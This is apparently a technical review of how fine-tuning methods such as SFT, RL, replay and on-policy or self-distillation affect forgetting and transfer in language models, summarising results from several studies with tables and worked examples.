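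Forgetting also depended on the learning rate when the 7-billion-parameter model learned science and then tool use. With SFT at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in both stages, the model reached 64% on tool use but lost much of the science it had just learned. When Joshi and colleagues lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and halved the batch size in the second stage only, the model kept its science and its general abilities about as well as it did with SDFT. The model also avoided catastrophic forgetting in a longer sequence that added the bar exam, but they had to choose settings for each stage.

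### No warning during training

Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the parameters had moved, in absolute and relative terms and by three different norms, along with the loss on the new task. None of these measures differed noticeably between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't, so they couldn't replace testing old abilities as a way to spot a harmful run. Weight changes were also poor predictors of forgetting in ParityMNIST. The best predictor there was KL divergence, which Joshi and colleagues don't report tracking. Stopping earlier wouldn't have been a simple remedy, because catastrophic forgetting began early in training.

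Testing retention can take fairly little work, however. Scores in most of the nine categories rose and fell together across settings. Testing only three of them (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as the full suite on tool use and the bar exam. A search that lowers the learning rate when the average drop exceeds two points, and raises it otherwise, required four SFT configurations per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for science and tool use, and on the bar exam its joint utility was within 2.7 points of the best.

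### Why smaller steps do less damage

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether low learning rates reduce forgetting only because the model learns less. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations at a range of learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and compared those with the same SFT training loss. At any given loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the starting model's.

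Rofin and colleagues found that doubling the size of an update step roughly doubles the change in the representations but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, because a long step starts to overshoot. For example, if a step of size s changes the representations by s and lowers the loss by 2s − s², then a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, which is 0.53 units of change per unit of improvement. A step of 0.8 lowers it by 0.96, which is 0.83 units of change per unit of improvement. In this example, the longer steps reach the target sooner but change the representations nearly 60% more for the same improvement.

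Forgetting also depends on the starting model. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this leaves a model "sharper", meaning that small changes to its parameters alter its predictions more. Sharper checkpoints forgot more when fine-tuned at the same learning rate. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting jumped at the point in pretraining when its developers began to lower the rate. This timing suggests that sharpness caused the forgetting but doesn't prove it. The study also matches models by training loss rather than by performance on new conversations, so it explains why settings matter but doesn't show which ones produce the most useful model.

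Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, did measure performance on the new task. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to do medical calculations. Models trained at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ averaged 2.4 points lower on the calculations than those trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶ (53.4% against 55.8%), but 31.1 points higher on general benchmarks (69.2% against 38.1%).

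They also derive a bound on forgetting for a simplified model of SFT, in which each update moves the model's probabilities part of the way towards the training data. If training must lower the loss on the new task by Δ, then

rise in loss on old text ≤ k₁ · Δ + k₂ · Δ² · λ

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so the bound never reaches zero. It is only an upper limit, and a lower limit on possible damage doesn't guarantee less actual damage, but it agrees with the experiments: low rates removed most of the loss and, in some cases, not all of it.

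In a second result, the largest step that keeps forgetting under a given limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example. An answer with a quarter as many improbable tokens therefore allows steps twice as large. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when training models to classify shopping results. When the training answers were bare labels, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶, but when they included written reasoning, the higher rate did more damage. In the medical runs at the higher rate, giving improbable tokens less weight in the loss raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2%.

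Lin and colleagues studied only fixed training data, but their formula suggests why on-policy training might tolerate high learning rates. A model rarely writes tokens that it considers improbable, so training on its own text should leave more room for large steps. On this view, the learning rate and the source of the text both help explain forgetting, because training on another model's text risks serious forgetting when the steps are large but keeps it acceptable when they are small.

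### The price of a low rate, and a way around it

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates preserved more English, with diminishing returns, but the number of steps grew in inverse proportion to the rate, so a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps.

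Replay let the models learn Spanish quickly at a high learning rate with much less forgetting than usual. Before fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues sampled ordinary text from the starting model, then mixed it into the training data so that training also reinforced the model's old behaviour.

They tried the same idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. When given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalising changes in its predictions on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on passages from another model's pretraining data, but ordinary next-token training on those passages caused more forgetting than using no replay.

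The Verilog examples were fixed and off-policy, so learning a new task without forgetting doesn't require on-policy data for that task. But replay also gives the model practice at the old behaviour, which SFT on new data with a low learning rate does not.

Neither remedy helps a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond the usual 20 or so, and it could then learn Spanish only by forgetting English, even with replay. Most of their experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. Capacity alone can't explain the forgetting in the Qwen experiments, because gentler settings removed most of it at the same model size, and harsh settings still caused it in the 14-billion-parameter model.

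### Does the on-policy advantage survive tuning?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings for both SFT and RL, and SFT still forgot more, so the case for on-policy data does not rest only on badly tuned baselines. Their chemistry task used the same question set as the science task above. The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Both papers found that when models were trained on chemistry with SFT, forgetting grew steeply at the highest gains. Joshi and colleagues never compare SFT with RL on that task, so their results do not contradict the finding that RL forgets less.

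Chen and colleagues had already tried cutting the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The model forgot less but missed its target on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two. That test used Self-SFT, not the 70-billion-parameter teacher's answers, and it may have stopped too soon. Marek and colleagues found that the product of learning rate and steps is roughly constant for a given amount of learning. With a tenth of the rate and five times as many steps, the test reached only half the original product. The lower-rate 8-billion-parameter MMLU runs by Joshi and colleagues used a fifth of the original rate but, because of smaller batches, eight times as many steps, so their product was 1.6 times the original. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and Marek and colleagues' finding comes from very small models.

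More training doesn't always make up for a lower learning rate. On science, Joshi and colleagues found that three epochs at a low rate still did worse than two at a higher one. Lin and colleagues found that a coding model learning mathematics did best at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and that a rate ten times lower limited its learning.

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across self-distillation methods, including SDFT. SFT learned the most on most tasks, but most self-distillation settings kept more of the older abilities than SFT did at the same level of learning.

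*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that RL is less sensitive to settings. It compares SFT and GRPO on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over a range of learning rates and training lengths. GRPO forgot little at every setting. SFT at high learning rates improved accuracy on the images but caused catastrophic forgetting in other areas. In a separate test on spatial reasoning, the researchers took the vision encoder (the part that turns images into input for the language model) out of each trained model and retrained it. The SFT model's encoder still did worse than the original encoder, while the GRPO model's did about as well.

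GRPO may cause more forgetting when the training tasks are harder. CIFAR is old and widely used, but Luo and colleagues chose newer, less familiar tasks, and models trained on them with GRPO forgot substantially. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this forgetting, and it slowed the learning of new tasks.

### Is tolerance of poor tuning the real benefit?

An on-policy method still has a practical advantage if SFT can match it only after careful tuning. Developers often choose settings by the score on the new task, so they may not notice that the model is getting worse at other tasks. The right learning rate also depends on the model, the task and the training text, so one that worked before may fail on the next dataset. In a long series of fine-tuning rounds, one bad setting can erase what the model learned earlier.

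Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computing as SFT for training, or 1.3 times once they count the retention tests. A developer with good tests could use SFT instead and put the saved computing into trying several settings. This works only for abilities that the tests measure, or that rise and fall with the measured ones. A method that does less damage across a wide range of settings is more useful when the important abilities are hard to list in advance.

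This tolerance does not show that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. The Llama reruns contradict that stronger claim, at least for MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter model, where SFT on another model's answers matched GRPO's gain with no average loss. The bar-exam results support it, since no SFT setting in the sweep came close to SDFT on that task, which demanded more learning. On-policy training seems to matter most when a model has to learn more than it can in small steps.

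## Controlled experiments: performance on unfamiliar tasks

A model that forgets less may still fail to apply a new skill to unfamiliar tasks. The best-known study of this problem concluded that models trained with RL learn rules that carry over to such tasks, while models trained with SFT memorise their training examples. Later experiments closed much of the gap with better SFT data, so it is unclear how much of the original difference was due to on-policy data.

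### New rules for an old task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The image versions also allowed visual changes, with red suits instead of black ones in the card game and cities around the world instead of New York in the navigation task.

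Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of compute. The table gives success rates in per cent. The navigation figures for changed direction words are success rates on single steps.

| Task | Change in the test | Shared checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards' values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
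| Cards, images | Face cards' values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | Direction words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | Direction words | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, images | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, images | Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved the score in every row and SFT lowered it, but the size of the changes varied a lot. RL gained only about three points on the new card values. The benchmark in the last row has 18 routes, so the figures correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes, and SFT's decline is a single route. Navigation also remained harder than the single-step scores indicate. With new direction words in the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

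The card test allowed up to five attempts, with feedback after each wrong one. The RL runs had practised under the same conditions, whereas the SFT data consisted of correct answers given at the first attempt. When Chu and colleagues ran RL with a single attempt per puzzle, it gained 0.48 points on the new card values, compared with 5.99 for ten attempts. Some of RL's advantage therefore seems to come from learning to use feedback. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on sequences containing mistakes and feedback messages, and performance on the new values still fell. They concluded that SFT itself, not its data, caused the drop, although the new data did not vary the rule.

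RL also depended on the SFT stage before it. Without that stage, the starting model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so every RL run failed. When too much SFT had left the checkpoint badly overfitted, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. The results therefore apply to RL that follows a moderate amount of SFT.

### From mathematics to other subjects

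Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked for transfer between subjects. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the solutions, either with long reasoning or without it, and the researchers kept the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. The "other reasoning" tests cover science, coding, planning and healthcare, and the "non-reasoning" tests include conversation, common sense and instruction-following. These are average scores in per cent:

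| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no long reasoning | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The figure of 51.0 is the average of RL's four scores on other reasoning; Huan and colleagues print 60.0, which doesn't match those scores.

SFT's low scores in the last column are mostly due to forgetting. For example, instruction-following fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after SFT with long reasoning. The "other reasoning" column is a better measure of transfer. In that column, SFT with long reasoning gained 15 points and RL gained 21. Most of both gains came from one planning test, on which the starting model scored 10.7% and all the trained models scored between 65% and 70%. Since the training covered only mathematics, part of that jump may have come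 from a raw pretrained model learning to answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, SFT with long reasoning gained about one point on average, while RL gained more than nine. Coding scores fell from 29.7% to 21.9% with SFT and rose to 40.6% with RL.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models, and those trained with RL generally transferred their gains in mathematics to other tasks better. This survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because the models also differ in their data and starting points. The survey's main measure divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics, which gives higher scores to models that learned little mathematics. For example, the SFT model without long reasoning scores 742 on other reasoning tasks and the RL model scores 80, even though the RL model did better on average in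 both groups of tests.

### Prompts that never change

In Chu and colleagues' training data, face cards always counted as 10, so a model could ignore the sentence that gave their value. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explained SFT's failure. The experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the text version of the card game. The SFT data for Sokoban named the directions "up", "down", "left" and "right", while some test prompts asked for numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary puzzles and none of those with renamed directions.

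The researchers then built a fake version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The same model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new instruction and answered in its training vocabulary.

To remedy this, Lin, Sang and colleagues varied the prompts. For each Sokoban training example, they drew four random words to stand for the directions and explained them in the prompt. Success with numbered directions rose from 0% to 89%, and success on the fake test fell to 0%.

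Varied prompts didn't solve the card problem that Chu and colleagues had posed. Training with several different values for the face cards raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5, but it stayed near 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Those values call for arithmetic with larger numbers than the face cards had in training. Written reasoning made the difference there, as the results for Qwen show (in per cent):

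| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Numbered directions | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | Face cards 11–13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

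SFT with both changes beat RL in every column. A Llama model gave similar results except on five cards, where RL led by 37% to 23%. The RL baseline was not always strong. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles. Lin, Sang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score across the tests, including the unfamiliar versions. This probably inflates every method's scores. The choice of checkpoint matters for SFT because its success rate on renamed instructions often rose briefly early in training and then collapsed.

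The reasoning in this SFT data came from a different model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on each task. The data was therefore off-policy, but it still produced good transfer. This shows that a student model doesn't need to write its own training text. It doesn't show that RL is unnecessary, because producing the data required RL on Qwen3-8B.

### Stopping too early

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT can also look worse than it is when training is too short. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning, written by Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, the model had improved a lot in mathematics and a little in coding and science, but had become worse at following instructions, similar to what Huan and colleagues found. They then continued for eight epochs. Scores on several unfamiliar tasks fell at first, recovered,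 and ended above the starting model's.

Response length followed the opposite course. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later, its responses became shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues infer that a model learns to write long reasoning before it learns to reason usefully. Transfer after one epoch was even weaker at a lower learning rate, so low learning rates that protect old abilities can also leave long reasoning only partly learned if training is short.

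The quality and form of the solutions mattered too. The first three datasets below use the same mathematics problems. Scores are in per cent.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
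| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown puzzles, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, so an experimenter who used only those would conclude that SFT transfers badly. Countdown puzzles involve only simple arithmetic, yet training on reasoning about them improved scores in competition mathematics, coding and science. Ren and colleagues attribute this to general habits in the reasoning, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

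Weaker models benefited less from the same data. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered after the dip but gained less than the 14-billion-parameter model, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model made little progress or got worse on every test. The small models also kept writing very long responses. Training on long reasoning transferred well in strong models but also made them more likely to answer harmful requests.

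In all these runs, another model or a person wrote the training text. Using DeepSeek-R1 in place of Qwen3-32B gave similar results, so the transfer did not depend on a teacher from the student's own model family. Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computing and GRPO is sensitive to the design of its reward. SFT also trained on solutions from a larger model, which GRPO did not use.

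### Who wrote the solutions

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied which model wrote the SFT solutions while keeping the problems the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, then used the resulting RL model to generate one set of solutions and Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, to generate another. In the first experiment, they trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-7B on either set or a mixture, with one correct solution for each solvable problem. They tested all the models on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others, ranging from science exams to flight booking.

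The mathematics scores were nearly equal after training, at 50.9% with RL, 51.3% with SFT on the RL model's solutions and 50.3% with SFT on Qwen3-14B's. Differences on the other subjects are therefore not due to one model having learned more mathematics. The last column below leaves out MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, two broad knowledge tests.

| Training | All twelve other benchmarks | Without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
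|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model's and 30% Qwen3-14B's | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

RL transferred best to unfamiliar tasks, followed by SFT on a mixture of text, SFT on text from the RL model, and SFT on text from the stronger model. But much of the difference comes from the two MMLU-Pro tests. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored about 1% on both, compared with 9% and 21% for the starting model and about 10% for guessing among the ten options. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. Without these tests, the gap between the two text sources shrinks from 3.8 points to about 1.4, and the best mixture scores nearly the same as RL.

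The failure on MMLU-Pro still matters to anyone who uses the model, but it looks more like forgetting how to answer multiple-choice questions than like failing to extend mathematical reasoning. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of it, since Hou and colleagues used a single rate for SFT that was ten times the rate for RL.

Some of the differences between mixtures may be due to chance, because Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. The model trained on a half-and-half mixture scored 35.4% on the twelve benchmarks, lower than the models trained on the 70/30 mixture and on mixtures with much more of Qwen3-14B's text. There is no obvious reason for this dip.

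The researchers collected the RL model's solutions once, after RL had finished, and the solutions did not change as the new model learned, so they are not on-policy data. They are probably close to what the starting model would write, though, because the RL model was trained from the same Qwen2.5-7B. The jigsaw experiments on forgetting used the same kind of data. Both comparisons test whether training text should resemble the model's own, but the two sources of text also differ in ability and style.

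### How many solutions

With one solution per problem, SFT used far less text than RL, which had sampled eight responses to each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT datasets in steps, starting with one correct solution to each of about 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. This smaller set transferred better than the original one of about 15,000, perhaps because it left out problems that were too hard for the model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) develops a related idea for models that process images and tries to close the gap in generalization by filtering the SFT data. In Hou and colleagues' summary, it explains the gap by RL's implicit preference for problems of medium difficulty.

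Next they matched the number of correct responses that RL had sampled for each problem, about 39,600 in all. This brought SFT close to RL. Finally they added about 98,600 responses with wrong final answers, for a total of 138,000, the same number RL had used. On the twelve benchmarks, SFT on the RL model's text then scored 43.7%, against 43.8% for RL. SFT on a mixture with 10% of the text from Qwen3-14B scored 44.4%. That lead over RL is about the size of the uncertainty from the test questions alone, so it is safer to treat the two as equal.

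The benefit of training on wrong answers is surprising, because SFT makes those answers more probable. Hou and colleagues used two other models to grade the intermediate steps in 10,000 wrong responses from each source. The steps were graded entirely or mostly correct in 82% to 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong responses with additional correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4%.

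More data from Qwen3-14B helped much less, raising the score only from 34.9% to 36.7%, so the gap between the two sources widened from 3.8 points to 7.0. This is the strongest evidence in the study that it matters which model wrote the text, because a shortage of examples can no longer explain the difference. The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the large-scale comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base as the starting model. Training on Qwen3-14B's text then gave 39.7%, compared with 42.1% for the RL model's text and 42.5% for RL itself. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same generation as Qwen3-8B-Base, so its text may have differed less from that model's own output.

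Training longer on fewer solutions did not have the same effect. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of responses over several epochs, using roughly the same amount of computing, transfer got worse. Ren and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with eight passes over 2,500 examples beating one pass over 20,000. But they varied the number of problems, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the problems and varied the number of solutions to each. Ren and colleagues also used very long reasoning by another model, which takes many passes to learn, while the text Hou and colleagues used was probably easier for the model to fit. Variety was useful in both studies, since Ren and colleagues got their best results from eight passes over all 20,000 examples.

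### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare methods for solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138 methods, including case analysis, the pigeonhole principle and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and most were rare. Counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, one solution per problem from the RL model covered 101, eight per problem covered 132, and the responses sampled during RL covered 137.

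Models trained on more solutions per problem also used the rare methods more often on the two MMLU-Pro tests. To check whether the training data caused this, the researchers trained one model only on solutions that used common methods. That model used rare methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, 40 of them in correct answers. The model trained on the RL model's ordinary solutions used them 550 times, 108 of them in correct answers.

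This supports part of the explanation, since removing rare methods from the data made the model use them less. But their use differed by only a fifth, while the number of correct answers involving them differed by a factor of 2.7, so the second model must also have been better at these questions for some other reason. MMLU-Pro is poorly suited to separating these two causes because SFT so often disrupted the models' answers there. Some of the methods, such as case analysis, could plausibly help outside mathematics, but it is harder to see how p-adic valuations, a tool of number theory, would.

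A theorem about a very small transformer accompanies the experiments. Each question has K correct answers, and an ordinary prompt contains a cue for each. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the others are rare. An unfamiliar prompt contains only one cue, and only the matching answer is correct. After RL, the model answers correctly whichever cue appears. After SFT, it is reliably correct if the matching answer made up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but correct at most half the time if that share was 1/K or less.

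For K = 100 these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four answers can each have a 22% share, so the guarantee can't cover a long list of methods, however large the dataset. RL's success depends on the model starting with no preference among the right answers and following the exact gradient. Lochab and colleagues showed that, from an uneven start, policy gradient training tends to concentrate on whichever right answer was already common. A few methods also dominated the RL model's text in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

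### On-policy data, or RL as a package?

The comparisons in these studies do not all test the same thing:

| Comparison | What differs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL in Chu and colleagues | Author, reward, variety of responses, practice with feedback | RL as a package |
| SFT and RL in Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues | Author, reward, number of responses per problem | RL as a package |
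| Fixed and varied prompts in Lin, Sang and colleagues | Wording of the prompts | SFT data, with no on-policy text |
| Two sources of SFT data in Hou and colleagues | Author of the solutions | Text close to the starting model, but not on-policy |
| 138,000 SFT responses and RL in Hou and colleagues | Fresh sampling, and the use of rewards | Whether RL adds anything once its final model has written the data |

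In the last comparison, a fixed dataset gave the same average as RL, which suggests that transfer doesn't require fresh samples at every step. However, the researchers had to finish RL before they could collect that dataset. The source comparison favours text close to the starting model, but Ren and colleagues got broad transfer from entirely off-model text, so transfer doesn't always require such closeness.

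None of these five studies tested Iterative-SFT, which prevented most forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Testing it could show whether fresh on-policy text improves transfer without the rest of RL. The closest existing test compares on-policy with off-policy distillation.

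## Experiments with a teacher that corrects the model's own text

Comparing SFT with RL doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. On-policy distillation allows a cleaner test, because a teacher can score every token whether the student or the teacher wrote the text.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models, borrowing from DAgger the idea of having an expert advise on the states the learner itself reaches. The students had 77 to 800 million parameters and learned from a 3-billion-parameter teacher to summarise news, translate and solve school mathematics problems. On-policy distillation improved them about twice as much as the distillation methods then in common use (2.1 times on summarisation, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic). On summarisation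 and arithmetic, the on-policy runs used the same forward KL loss as one of the older methods, which trained on reference answers, so the two differed only in the training text.

### How one training step works

Thinking Machines run on-policy distillation as a small change to an RL program:

1. The student samples responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each response and gives the log-probability of every token in it. It writes nothing itself, so a single pass through the text is enough.
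3. For each token, the program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is that token's advantage.
4. An ordinary policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.
5. The updated student samples new responses.

The loss at each position is the reverse KL between the two models' next-token probabilities after the same preceding text s:

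loss at s = Σ π_student(v | s) · log( π_student(v | s) / π_teacher(v | s) )

The advantage in step 3 estimates the negative of this sum from one sampled token. Other implementations compute the whole sum.

Suppose the student has written "2 + 3 × 4 =" and gives a probability of 0.6 to "20", which comes from adding first, and 0.4 to "14". The teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. If the student samples "20", the advantage is log 0.01 − log 0.6 = −4.1, and "20" becomes less probable. If it samples "14", the advantage is log 0.99 − log 0.4 = 0.9, and "14" becomes more probable. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −2.1, so the loss at this position is 2.1. In GRPO, by contrast, every token in a response has the same advantage.

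Each score covers a single token and ignores that token's effect on later ones. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that started a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong answer at the end received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

### Mathematics for less computing

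Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. They didn't run SFT to the same score, but they estimate from a trend line that it would need about 2 million prompts. That would take 9 times as much additional compute as on-policy distillation, or 30 times if one includes the compute for generating the teacher's answers.

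For RL, they cite results from Qwen3's developers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

This reduction in compute requires a teacher that is already strong. In another test, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, but only because RL had already produced the skills it was learning. They also trained a student on 5,120 of its own responses to one calculus problem, and it roughly matched the teacher on AIME. The student presumably had little new mathematics to learn from a teacher with the same origins, so the result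 is better evidence that a teacher's scores convey a lot of information than that a skill can spread far from one example.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who wrote the text, because the SFT stage also used a different teacher from the on-policy stage and trained the model on the written tokens rather than the teacher's probabilities.

### Restoring what a model has forgotten

Thinking Machines studied forgetting in a second experiment. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents and still followed instructions, so it trained Qwen3-8B on the documents, either alone or mixed with the model's own answers to general chat prompts.

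| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last stage, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, and the prompts were unrelated to the documents. Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability. The document score also rose. The teacher knew almost nothing about the documents, so the student probably got better at using what it had already learned.

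No mixture of documents and chat kept the original instruction-following score. LoRA, which restricts how the parameters can change, didn't prevent the loss either, and the model learned less. Chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which is further evidence in favour of training on text close to the model's own.

Even training on chat data alone lowered the score, as did SFT on Qwen3-32B's own answers. Thinking Machines tentatively attributes the second result to sampling error. On-policy distillation doesn't have this problem when the student and teacher are identical, because their log-probabilities are equal, so every token's advantage is zero and the student doesn't change. If the student later drifts, training moves it back toward the fixed teacher.

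The experiment did not include a run in which Qwen3-8B both wrote the chat responses for the last stage and supplied its full probabilities. The recovery could therefore be due as much to the extra information in those probabilities as to the use of the student's own text.

### SDFT: a teacher made from a demonstration

Thinking Machines could use an old copy of the model as the teacher because it still had the ability they wanted to restore. When a skill is new, no earlier copy has it, so Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, relied on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

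In their method, SDFT, the student sees only the question. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration added to its prompt and an instruction to answer in its own words. The student writes a response, the teacher scores it token by token, and the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's. After each step, the teacher's parameters also move a little towards the student's:

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

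With α = 0.02, for example, the teacher keeps 98% of its old parameter values and takes 2% from the student. This exponential moving average lets the teacher improve during training without following every noisy update. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from reverse KL but found forward KL worked best in practice.

One experiment tested whether a model with a demonstration in its prompt makes a good teacher on a tool-use task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right tool call 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats for this teacher and 1.26 nats for a model trained with SFT on the demonstrations. The teacher therefore did the task correctly while staying closer to the starting model than the SFT model did, which is the kind of solution *RL's Razor* recommends on theoretical grounds.

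On chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, SDFT reached higher accuracy than SFT and lost little performance on six older benchmarks, while SFT lost a lot. Adding a repair stage like the one at Thinking Machines after SFT recovered only part of the lost performance. But Shenfeld and colleagues chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* later found that well-tuned SFT comes much closer to SDFT.

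A model trained with SDFT on the three skills in sequence kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones. With SFT, performance on each skill fell soon after training moved on to the next.

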